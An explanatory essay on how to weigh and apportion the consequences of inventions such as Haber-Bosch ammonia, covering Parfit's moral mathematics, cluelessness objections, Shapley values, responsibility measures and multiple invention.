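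A man born in 1990 beside a bay that fertilizer run-off has filled with algae cannot say that ammonia made him worse off, since without it his parents would probably never have met. On a strict person-affecting view, the pollution has not harmed him on balance, and the same goes for everyone else in his position. Parfit thought this reasoning was mistaken. He proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, even if it is worse for nobody in particular. He looked for a principle that would also cover cases where the numbers differ, but admitted that he had not found one.

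The table applies three methods to the same figures for ammonia, in millions of lives. The figures count people fed as the good and war deaths as the harm, and leave out pollution.

| Method | Good | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added lives count in full | 4,000 | at most 150 | at least +3,850 |
| Only people who would have existed anyway count (one in ten of the 4,000) | 400 | at most 150 | at least +250 |
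| Expectations in 1909, with added lives counted in full | 250 | 0.5 | +249.5 |

The first row uses the estimate of 4 billion people born since 1908 and the rough upper limit for war deaths. It counts each death as cancelling one added life, which is crude because a soldier who dies at twenty loses only part of a life. Correcting for that would raise the balance.

Without synthetic nitrogen, the population would have been smaller, partly because fewer people would have been born and partly because more would have starved. The second row counts only those who would have starved as saved, and their assumed share, a tenth of the 4 billion, is a guess. The balance stays positive as long as their share is at least 3.75 per cent, or 150 million people.

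This row also leaves out Parfit's point, because it counts how many people would have been born, regardless of who they were. A strict version counts only people who would have existed with or without the invention. That includes nearly all the soldiers of the First World War, who were born before the first ammonia plant opened, but very few of the 4 billion. The strict version could therefore easily show more harm than good. That seems a better reason to distrust the strict version than to condemn fertilizer.

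The third row uses invented estimates for a well-informed observer in July 1909, when Haber and Le Rossignol showed BASF their apparatus. The observer gives the process an even chance of working in a factory, because the catalyst is too expensive and several eminent chemists have failed. If it works, the observer expects it to support 500 million additional people, and sees a one-in-five chance that a country cut off from Chilean saltpetre will use it to prolong a war, causing 5 million deaths. Multiplying by these probabilities gives an expected 250 million additional people supported and 500,000 deaths.

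Developing the process looks like an excellent choice on these numbers, though not nearly as good as the first row suggests. But an expected value applies to a particular decision at a particular time. When Haber helped expand the production of explosives in the middle of the war, the chance was no longer one in five, so that decision needs its own calculation.

### Effects that nobody can predict

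None of these tallies is complete, because ammonia is still having effects. James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is a fatal problem for consequentialism. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) sets out the argument in steps. Acts that affect who is born typically have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many important acts are of this kind, and a great many trivial ones help to bring such acts about. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total, so judging acts by their consequences gives us almost no guidance.

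Greaves argues that the distant effects of an act do not fade away, because a child who exists only because someone was delayed goes on to do a lifetime of things, and so do that child's descendants. Nor can we expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If each of 10,000 independent effects is equally likely to save one life or cost one, the total will typically be about 80 lives away from zero, and with a million effects it will be about 800. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act has greater actual value than another.

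Expected value is better at handling effects we can't predict. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but refusing to help her might too, and neither is more plausible. The two possibilities cancel out in the expected sum, leaving only the effects we have some reason to predict. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can produce contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, dividing the possibilities into red and not red makes the chance of red a half, but dividing them into ten colours makes it a tenth. Greaves answers that this rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle. People sensibly use something like it for coins of unknown bias,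 as do statisticians who begin a medical trial with a neutral assumption.

The problem is harder when there are real arguments on both sides. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so they do not simply cancel out. Ammonia raises the same problem on a far larger scale. A bigger population means more people to invent things and care for each other, but also more emissions and less wild land.

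Greaves suggests that in such cases a rational person might have to keep a set of probabilities instead of settling on one. Suppose developing ammonia has the higher expected value on some members of the set, and leaving it alone does on others. A liberal rule permits both choices, because it forbids an option only if a single alternative beats it on every member. A restrictive rule permits neither, because it forbids an option if an alternative beats it on any member. Greaves also allows that a sceptic may be right that people should just settle on their best probabilities and act on them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between the easy and hard cases fails, and that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes.

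Other replies try to weaken Lenman's argument. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* draws on statistical theory to argue that even if we cannot trace one act's distant effects, we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to turn out better. Making food cheaper is plausibly one of them. Dorsey's *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world, which few people treat as a reason to stop believing in that world. A post on the EA Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that the question of what matters is separate from whether we can reliably track it.

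These replies may well save consequentialism as a theory, but they are less helpful for giving Haber a final score, because nobody can estimate the true total. We can still judge inventors by the effects that people could reasonably predict, which is one more reason to prefer expected value.

### One person's loss and another person's gain

John Rawls would object to the sum even if every number in it were certain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. It makes sense to put up with pain at the dentist's for healthy teeth later, because the same person gets both. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as though one person's gain could make up for another's loss, but a soldier killed by a shell in 1916 gets nothing from a good harvest in 1970.

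John Taurek went further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Suppose you have a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek thought that, other things being equal, you could fairly toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. If the five die, each loses their own life, but nobody suffers a loss five times as large. If Taurek is right, "3,850 million lives" does not measure how much better an outcome is, because it is not that much better for anyone.

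Parfit replied that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person. If each of the five counts as much as the one, five count for more. Adding up lives does not require pretending that they all belong to one big person, and a consequentialist can admit that the dead soldier has received no compensation. The sum ranks outcomes without showing that everyone benefits from the better one. Taurek's coin flip also becomes very hard to defend when the choice is between saving one person and saving a million.

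The reply is weaker when someone has to harm one person in order to help others. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a well-known case in which a doctor could secretly kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Simple addition favours the killing, and most people find that abominable. Some utilitarians accept the conclusion and say that our intuitions are unreliable in such strange cases. Others count a killing as worse than a death from natural causes, which could change the result for ammonia. If 400 million people escaped starvation and there were 150 million killings in war, counting each killing as three deaths would turn a balance of plus 250 million into minus 50 million. Since 150 million is a rough upper limit, the true balance might still be positive, but its sign would depend on a choice of weights that no historical evidence can settle.

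Another reply is that people can accept a risk of harm when they also expect to benefit. Ambulances occasionally run people over, but everyone can accept having them because they lower each person's overall risk of dying. Anyone an ambulance kills also stood to benefit from it, and so was not simply sacrificed for others. This reply works fairly well for dynamite in a mining town, where the people at risk from accidents may also use the new railway, but badly for ammonia in the First World War. The first ammonia plant opened only a year before the war began, and most of the food grown with ammonia came decades later, so the soldiers took the risk with almost no prospect of sharing in the benefit.

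## How can one total be divided among many contributors?

Counterfactual impact, or what the world would have lost without a person, measures credit well for someone who acts alone, but it overcounts when a result needed several people. Suppose an inventor and an engineer together produce a good worth 100, and neither could have produced any of it alone. The world would lose all 100 if either one were missing, so each gets credit for 100 and the credits add up to 200. Sempere's *Shapley values* gives an example in which saving a life takes a charity, an organisation that researches charities, a philosopher who makes them popular and a donor. Each has a counterfactual impact of one life, so together they get credit for four lives when only one was saved.

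The same measure can also undercount. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it. Ignoring any delay, each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, and neither gets any credit for calculus.

### Parfit's objection to equal shares

An obvious method is to divide the total equally among everyone who helped produce it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls this the share-of-the-total view and lists it first among five mistakes in moral mathematics.

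In his first case, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that brings them up. You are one of five people ready to do this, but you could instead save ten other people elsewhere on your own. If all five of you stand on the platform, your share of the hundred lives is twenty, which is more than ten. On this view, you should therefore join the other four. But they would have saved the miners without you, so the ten people die needlessly.

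Parfit tries subtracting from your share whatever you take away from other people's shares. Without you, the other four would each be credited with saving 25 lives instead of 20. Joining them reduces their combined credit by 20 lives, which cancels your own 20, so you should go and save the ten instead.

This revision fails in a second case, where all four possible rescuers are needed to save the hundred miners and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is 25, so under the revised view you should save the fifty, and the hundred miners die. The right answer requires also counting what you add to the others' shares. Joining raises each of the other three shares from zero to 25, which brings your total to 100.

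Parfit accepts that each of the four rescuers gets credit for all hundred miners, because each saves them, "not by himself, but with the help of the others". He abandons the idea of shares and says people should choose the act that would be followed by the greatest sum of benefits minus losses, however many other people help to cause them. Counting the same miners for every rescuer causes no problem, because each person compares only their own options and never adds their credit to anyone else's.

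Comparing single acts can miss harms that people cause together. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. Given what the other does, neither makes the victim any worse off, but Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He says an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. The group has to be the smallest one because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and a bystander, such as Fred Astaire, had all acted differently.

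Sometimes several groups tie for the smallest. In the poisoned lake case, two portions were enough and three people poured, so any two of them could have prevented the poisoning by holding back. Parfit finds the same difficulty when five people stand on a platform that needs four, and says his principle needs a further claim to deal with it.

Other philosophers have questioned the appeal to sets of acts. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson thinks consequentialists can judge acts one at a time. Eggleston agrees with Parfit that they should not, but thinks this commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part can matter morally, a claim inconsistent with his reasons for rejecting shares.

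### The Shapley value

Parfit's principle can help a rescuer decide where to go, but it does not determine how much of the benefit of ammonia is due to Haber and how much to Bosch. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published the best-known rule for dividing a joint result. Côté and Steuwer (2022) explain it in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* with the example of two farmers who need to move a lump of hardened magma that is too heavy for one. Whoever arrives first adds nothing, and whoever arrives second adds one lifted lump, although neither is the better worker. Averaging over the two possible orders of arrival gives each farmer half.

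The general rule is to line the contributors up in every possible order, note what each adds on joining those already there, and take each person's average. As a formula, the Shapley value of person i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group. n is the number of contributors, |S| is the number of people in S, and v(S) is the value S would produce by itself. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the contributors in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the value i adds to S.

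The rule is the only one with all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total. Two people who would add the same amount to every group get the same share. Someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. If people work on two separate projects, each person's overall share is the sum of their shares in the two projects.

Suppose a warmonger joins the inventor and the engineer and uses their invention to do harm worth 40, reducing the total from 100 to 60. The invention requires both the inventor and the engineer, so each has a counterfactual impact of 60. The warmonger's is −40. These impacts add up to 80, which is 20 more than the total. To calculate the Shapley values, we need to consider the six orders in which the three people could join.

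| Order of joining | Inventor adds | Engineer adds | Warmonger adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor, engineer, warmonger | 0 | 100 | −40 |
| Engineer, inventor, warmonger | 100 | 0 | −40 |
| Inventor, warmonger, engineer | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Warmonger, inventor, engineer | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Engineer, warmonger, inventor | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Warmonger, engineer, inventor | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 36.7 | 36.7 | −13.3 |

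The averages add up to 60, as they should. The fourth property allows the good and the harm to be divided separately. The good needed two people, who get 50 each. The harm needed all three, so each bears a third of it, or 13.3. The inventor's 36.7 is therefore 50 for the good minus 13.3 for the war. This looks odd because the inventor bears as much of the war as the warmonger does. The calculation leaves out who wanted a war and who could have seen it coming, so the numbers would be the same if the third person were a porter who accidentally dropped a crate of explosives.

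### Adding an idle rival

Suppose there was also a rival who could have made the same invention but never worked on it. There are now 24 orders, and the results change a good deal.

| | Counterfactual impact, no rival | Shapley value, no rival | Counterfactual impact, with rival | Shapley value, with rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | 60 | 36.7 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Rival | – | – | 0 | 13.3 |
| Engineer | 60 | 36.7 | 60 | 50 |
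| Warmonger | −40 | −13.3 | −40 | −16.7 |
| Sum | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

The inventor now adds something only when arriving after the engineer and before the rival, which happens in four of the 24 orders. The inventor adds 100 in two of them and 60 in the other two, where the warmonger is already there. The average is 320 divided by 24, or 13.3. The rival is in the same position and so gets the same credit, despite having stayed at home. The credit of the engineer, whom nobody could replace, rises by 13.3, although the engineer does nothing differently.

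The same thing happens in Sempere's example of a job in which a person can produce a value of 100. If three qualified people apply, all of whom would otherwise be idle, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two it turns down.

Leaving out the idle rival would avoid rewarding idleness, but the inventor's share would then return to 36.7, as though nobody else could have done the work. The rule accounts for replaceability only by treating people who could have contributed as though they had. That is a poor way to decide whom to thank, though it may be acceptable in a negotiation, where someone who could do the job has real bargaining power.

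### Responsibility that need not add up

Credit for a fixed amount of good has to add up to that amount, or some of it is counted twice. It is much less obvious that blame has to add up in the same way. The Shapley value assigns half a death to each of Parfit's two gunmen. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, finds this counterintuitive but is not sure that it is wrong. It seems fine as a way of dividing up one death but wrong as a measure of guilt, because a murderer does not become half as guilty when a second murderer fires at the same moment.

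Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure in which people's degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person alone.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, it would be 1/501. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility.

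The measure also deals better with the idle rival, because anyone who did not help cause the outcome gets zero. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0 because his rock did not break the bottle. Suzy's is 1/2 because her throw would have been decisive if Billy had not thrown. Her degree rises to 1 if the analysis allows a contingency in which Billy throws perfectly and still misses. An inventor who beats a capable rival is in much the same position as Suzy.

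But these degrees are not shares of a total, which would have to add up to 1. In the 6–5 election they add up to 6, and in the 11–0 election to a little under 2. They can also hide differences between contributors. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes three players, where the third can bring about a result with either of the other two. All three have a degree of 1/2, although only the third is always needed. The Shapley value gives the third player two thirds and each of the others a sixth.

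Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected to have, given their beliefs before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If they all think each rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

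Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, show that judging people one at a time by their beliefs can leave everyone with almost no blame. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each thinks his own catch makes almost no difference. They all overfish and the fish die out, yet each fisherman's degree of blame is close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the blame of the group, which depends on how much the fishermen could have lowered the risk by coordinating and how difficult that would have been. The group is very much to blame if a meeting would have settled the matter, but hardly to blame if no two fishermen speak the same language. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members.

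This comes closer to ordinary blame, though it still leaves a lot out. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately ignore a person's intentions and alternatives. President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether dropping the bombs was reprehensible also requires asking what else he could have done. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein raises the more basic worry that the leading theories of causation cannot capture the morally important differences between people's causal contributions.

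### Sharing credit and choosing what to do

Sempere wants effective altruists to use Shapley values for choosing projects as well as for sharing credit. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. One project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, and two others cost $1,000 each and produce 10 each. If both give to the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If they fund the two small ones, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10, but the world gets 20 units instead of 15. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for the small ones, so someone who maximises Shapley value will choose the better outcome.

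In another example, ten people each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it to the public. The first release is enough to do all the damage, which totals 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person 1 million units of the damage.

The example of Alice and Bob supports Shapley values less than it seems to. If they are already funding the two small projects, neither has any reason to switch, because $1,000 alone does nothing for the large project. Counterfactual reasoning goes wrong only when both are already funding the large project and neither can improve the outcome by switching alone. Parfit had already dealt with cases like this. He holds that people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and should persuade the group to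 act that way if they can.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment that Sempere quotes, raises a more serious problem. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the large project. Alice can now complete it and produce 15 units, or produce 10 elsewhere. A simple application of the Shapley value gives her 7.5 for the first and 10 for the second, so choosing the higher score predictably makes the world worse. Ord suggests treating people who have already committed as part of the background, and using Shapley values only for decisions that are still open. If Alice's is the only open decision, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact, and she completes the large project.

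Sempere replies that Ord's approach invites manipulation. If Bob knows that Alice treats earlier commitments as fixed, he can pay first to get her to fund his favourite project, even though they could have done more good separately. This is a real danger for large funders that deal with each other every year. It matters much less when Bob has already paid and the situation will never come up again. In that case, Alice should do what produces more good.

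Sempere also argues that Shapley values give the right answers in Parfit's two rescue cases if the calculation includes what each person could do elsewhere. With Sempere's inputs, going elsewhere to save the ten people in the first case is worth 28, while joining the unnecessary rescue is worth 26. In the second case, joining is worth 62.5 and leaving is worth 50. These are the right answers, but Parfit's method gets them just by counting who lives.

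*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) continues the dispute by defending Parfit against the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a boy from malaria when the boy's mother chose to use the bednet. The post argues that the credits for several acts need not add up to the good they did. A reader commented that Wenar was discussing how to share credit, whereas Parfit's view is a rule for making decisions. The reader seems right. A donor deciding where to give should compare what would happen in each case, which doesn't require dividing the credit, but someone writing the history of the bednet does have to avoid counting the same saved life more than once.

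Even for sharing credit, the Shapley value depends on who counts as a contributor. If two engineers were necessary instead of one, the inventor's share of the good would fall from 50 to 33.3. Haber's credit would therefore depend on whether BASF counts as one contributor or as several hundred. Sempere admits that this gives people an incentive to split into as many separate parties as possible, and that the rule also ignores effort. Peter, who calls Anna about a project and leaves her to do all the work, gets as much credit as Pamela, who calls Anna and does half of it. Sempere now thinks Shapley values are imperfect for rewarding and punishing people.

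Applying the rule also requires facts that nobody has. Côté and Steuwer point out that it requires knowing what various hypothetical groups would have produced. For ammonia, these include what Haber and Mittasch would have achieved without Bosch, and what Bosch and Le Rossignol would have achieved without Haber. Four contributors can form 16 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty can form more than a million.

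## How much would have happened anyway?

Measuring one person's counterfactual impact requires imagining only one alternative world, the one without that person. Without Haber, someone else would probably have made synthetic ammonia, but later.

### How often people invent the same thing

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had listed 264. Merton (1963) added that the pattern itself was a multiple discovery, since scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed it out.

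According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones people make only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Some of his best evidence came from the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish, who kept many of his results to himself. Other people later found the same things independently, which is about as close as we can get to seeing what would have happened without him.

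Lists of multiple inventions can't show how common they are, because they leave out inventions that only one person made. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), avoided this problem by using a list compiled for another purpose, Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Of about 190 inventions between 1800 and 1970, 105 had more than one plausibly independent originator, counting people who described a workable idea or tried seriously to build it. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent of the total, more than one of them succeeded or came close. That is a large share, but well short of Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that independent teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time.

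Independent discovery is far less common in ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If respondents were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, so it is possible to see when two teams were working on the same protein. That happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins. US patent disputes over who invented something first give a rate of only 0.02 per cent.

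Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the chance for an important idea is 10 per cent a year, a figure Clancy uses only as an illustration, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years falls to 12 per cent, and the average wait is about ten years.

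Two recent papers use citation records to look for multiple discoveries. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examines 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old. It treats papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. Li and colleagues found many more large clusters of these discoveries than they would expect if the discoveries were independent chance events. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

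The conclusion seems too strong. One of their examples is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently in 1953, but James Watson and Francis Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. The displacement measure is also fragile. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that when one twin paper cites the other, that single citation can move the citing paper's score from the top of the scale to the bottom. A count based on this measure can therefore miss real twins and include false ones.

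### What a list of multiples leaves out

We can learn very little about timing from a list of multiples. Cavendish had found what we now call Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. This counts as a multiple, but a world that relied on Ohm would have got the law 46 years later. The parts of an invention can also exist for a long time before anyone puts them together. According to Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

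Even people looking for an answer can miss it for years. Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When the Cold War ended, it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

The lists also don't show whether the other version was any good. Potter counts the transistor as a multiple because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs did. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and almost certainly could not have with the materials of the time. Without Bell Labs, the world would have had his patent but no transistor radios.

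Some apparently independent discoveries were copies. Thomas Hancock worked out how to vulcanise rubber after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so he might not have done it without Goodyear. In other cases, people may have discovered different things. Kim and colleagues include the conservation of energy among their examples of simultaneous discovery, but *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) questions whether it was one.

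To judge how replaceable an inventor was, we need to know whether there was a rival, how far behind the rival was, how good the rival's version would have been, and whether the rival would have kept going without the inventor's example.

### The rivals of Haber and Bosch

Factories were already fixing nitrogen from the air when Haber demonstrated his apparatus in 1909. Ammonia synthesis was one of several competing processes, and *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (Travis, 2015) covers its rivals in the same chapter as Haber and Bosch.

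The Norwegians Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde passed air through an electric arc to combine its nitrogen and oxygen into nitric oxide, which could then be turned into nitric acid and nitrates. They began work at a small factory in Notodden in May 1905. Only 2 to 3 per cent of the gas leaving the furnaces was nitric oxide, and the process made money only because Norwegian hydroelectric power was so cheap. *1900 On the brink of famine*, a history by Hydro, the company that grew out of their venture, describes an earlier attempt that failed despite cheap hydroelectricity. Its equipment soon broke down, and its backers had given up by 1904.

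The arc process's high energy use was a basic weakness that engineers have still not overcome. *From the Birkeland–Eyde process towards energy-efficient plasma-based NOX synthesis* (2021) reports that the best modern version uses 2.4 megajoules per mole of nitrogen, or about 170 gigajoules per ton. It would have to use only about 0.7 megajoules per mole to compete fully with the route through ammonia.

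The German chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro reacted calcium carbide with nitrogen to make calcium cyanamide, which Frank announced in 1903. The compound contained about 20 per cent nitrogen, and farmers could spread it directly on their fields. Making the carbide took an electric furnace, but the process used considerably less electricity than the arc process. The cyanamide process was the main way of making synthetic ammonia until the Haber-Bosch process spread around the world. Ammonia Industry's *Ammonia technology portfolio* shows the gain in energy efficiency from the arc and cyanamide processes to Haber-Bosch.

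After the First World War, Georges Claude in France and Luigi Casale in Italy developed their own versions of ammonia synthesis, using much higher pressures than BASF. These are the closest substitutes for Haber's process, and they were running by the early 1920s. But they are not good evidence that a world without Haber would have had synthetic ammonia by then, because Claude and Casale knew that BASF had made the reaction work in a factory, which made their task much easier.

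There is no agreed date for when someone else would have invented the Haber-Bosch process. The number of people trying suggests it would have been soon. Potter counts it as a multiple discovery because Wilhelm Ostwald had also tried high pressure and metal catalysts, which was roughly the right approach. But Ostwald failed, and even after Haber succeeded, BASF still had to search for a long time to find a cheap catalyst. BASF had also been working on the electric arc process since about 1898. Without Haber, it might have turned to ammonia a little later, or it might have spent another decade improving the arc process. A delay of five to fifteen years seems plausible, but that is a guess.

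Even a short delay in developing Haber's process would have lasted into 1914, and Germany would have entered the war with cyanamide as its main source of synthetic nitrogen. Factories could turn cyanamide into ammonia, so Germany would still have had some synthetic nitrogen for shells without Haber's work. It would have been more expensive, and there would probably have been less of it.

### What a head start is worth

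If someone else would eventually have made the same invention, the inventor's impact is the effect of having it earlier. Write B(t) for the benefit in year t with the inventor, and R(t) for the benefit in that year if only the rival had done the work. The inventor's impact is the sum of the yearly differences:

Impact = Σ [B(t) − R(t)]

Suppose an invention produces a benefit of 1 unit in its first year, 2 in its second and so on, up to 100 in its hundredth. The gross total is 5,050 units. Without the inventor, a rival would have started in year 6. The inventor's added benefit depends on what the rival would have done next.

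The rival might have caught up at once, producing 6 units in year 6, just as the inventor did. The world would then have lost only the first five years' output, or 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units. Or the rival might have had to start from the beginning, producing 1 unit in year 6 and 2 in year 7, and stayed five years behind. The world would then have lost the same 15 units plus 5 units in each of the remaining 95 years, for a total of 490.

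Now add a war. It breaks out in year 5, and if the process exists by then, it does 200 units of harm.

| Without the inventor | Benefit due to the inventor | War harm due to the inventor | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival starts in year 6 and catches up at once | 15 | 200 | −185 |
| The rival starts in year 6 and stays five years late | 490 | 200 | +290 |
| Nobody else ever does it | 5,050 | 200 | +4,850 |

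The invention and its actual effects are the same in every row. In the first row, replaceability reverses the verdict because only the early effects depend on the inventor. The rival would have delivered nearly all the good, but would have been too late for the war. Replaceability can also make the verdict on the inventor better than the verdict on the invention, if the invention's main benefit comes early and its harms build up slowly.

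The result is extremely sensitive to when the rival would have started. If the rival would have started in year 5 instead of year 6, the war harm would have happened anyway, and the inventor would have added only the first four years of benefit. The inventor's total would then be +10 units instead of −185.

How long the rival stays behind matters just as much. If the rival starts in year 6 and stays five years behind before catching up, the gap must last more than 37 years for the inventor's impact to become positive.

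A rival may also do the job less well. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) gives a charity worker who saves ten lives a week credit for only one if her replacement would have saved nine. The same reasoning can increase an inventor's credit, because a small difference in quality adds up over a century. If the rival catches up at once but with a process that is always 10 per cent worse, the inventor adds 15 units from the head start and about 504 from the better process. Even after subtracting the war's harm, the impact is about +319.

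Nobody knows exactly when a rival would have succeeded, so it makes more sense to use probabilities. If we use the 10 per cent a year from Clancy's illustration as the chance that the rival starts in any given year, beginning with the first, there is a 59 per cent chance that the rival would have missed the war, and the expected harm due to the inventor is 118 units. The expected benefit is 90 units if the rival would catch up at once, which gives a net impact of −28, and 819 units if the whole curve would stay late, which gives +701. Averaging over dates removes the sudden jump between year 5 and year 6, but the sign of the net impact still depends on whether the rival would have caught up.

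There are two reasons to expect that a late starter in ammonia would have caught up eventually. First, most of the growth in fertilizer use came after the Second World War, when even a process that was fifteen years late would have been well established. Second, physics limits how little energy an ammonia plant can use. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the energy needed for a ton of ammonia as over 60 gigajoules in plants designed in the 1960s and 28 in the newest ones, with a theoretical minimum of about 19. As the best plants approach that minimum, the gap a late starter has to close shrinks.

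Haber probably affected the First World War much more than he affected the billions of people whom synthetic nitrogen feeds today. His net impact was not necessarily negative, because cyanamide would have supplied some of the explosives without him, and because the fertilizer of the 1920s and 1930s counts in his favor. Whether being replaceable would excuse his part in the war is a separate question.

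### The price of delaying the Green Revolution

The Green Revolution was another invention that fed a great many people. High-yielding crop varieties, mostly from a few international research centres, spread through poorer countries from the mid-1960s. *Two Blades of Grass*, an economics paper by Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), estimates what would have happened if the Green Revolution had come later.

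The centres released improved varieties of wheat in 1965 and rice in 1966, but of cassava only in 1984. Gollin and colleagues compared the yields of crops that had improved varieties with the yields of crops that did not, across 90 developing countries. They then used the mix of crops each country had been growing beforehand to predict how much it would gain, and found that the countries with more to gain grew richer.

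| | Delayed 10 years | Delayed 25 years | Never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person in 2010 | −17% | −36% | −51% |
| Total income lost, 1965–2010 | $83 trillion | $167 trillion | $209 trillion |
| Additional people in 2010 | 223 million | 554 million | 935 million |

Gollin and colleagues regard the last column as the least plausible, because commercial breeders or national institutes might eventually have made the same advances. They think a delay of at least a decade is reasonable, though they admit nobody can know. The scale of the work is one reason to expect a long delay. Around 1960, India's national rice programme seems to have made no more than a few dozen crosses a year, while the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years.

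The ten-year delay accounts for 40 per cent of the income that would have been lost by 2010 if the Green Revolution had never happened. That makes lead time look far more valuable than it did for the inventor with the quick rival, but the calculation assumes that the new varieties' contribution would have stayed ten years behind throughout, so that in 2010 it would have been what it actually was in 2000. If national breeders had caught up faster, the loss would have been smaller.

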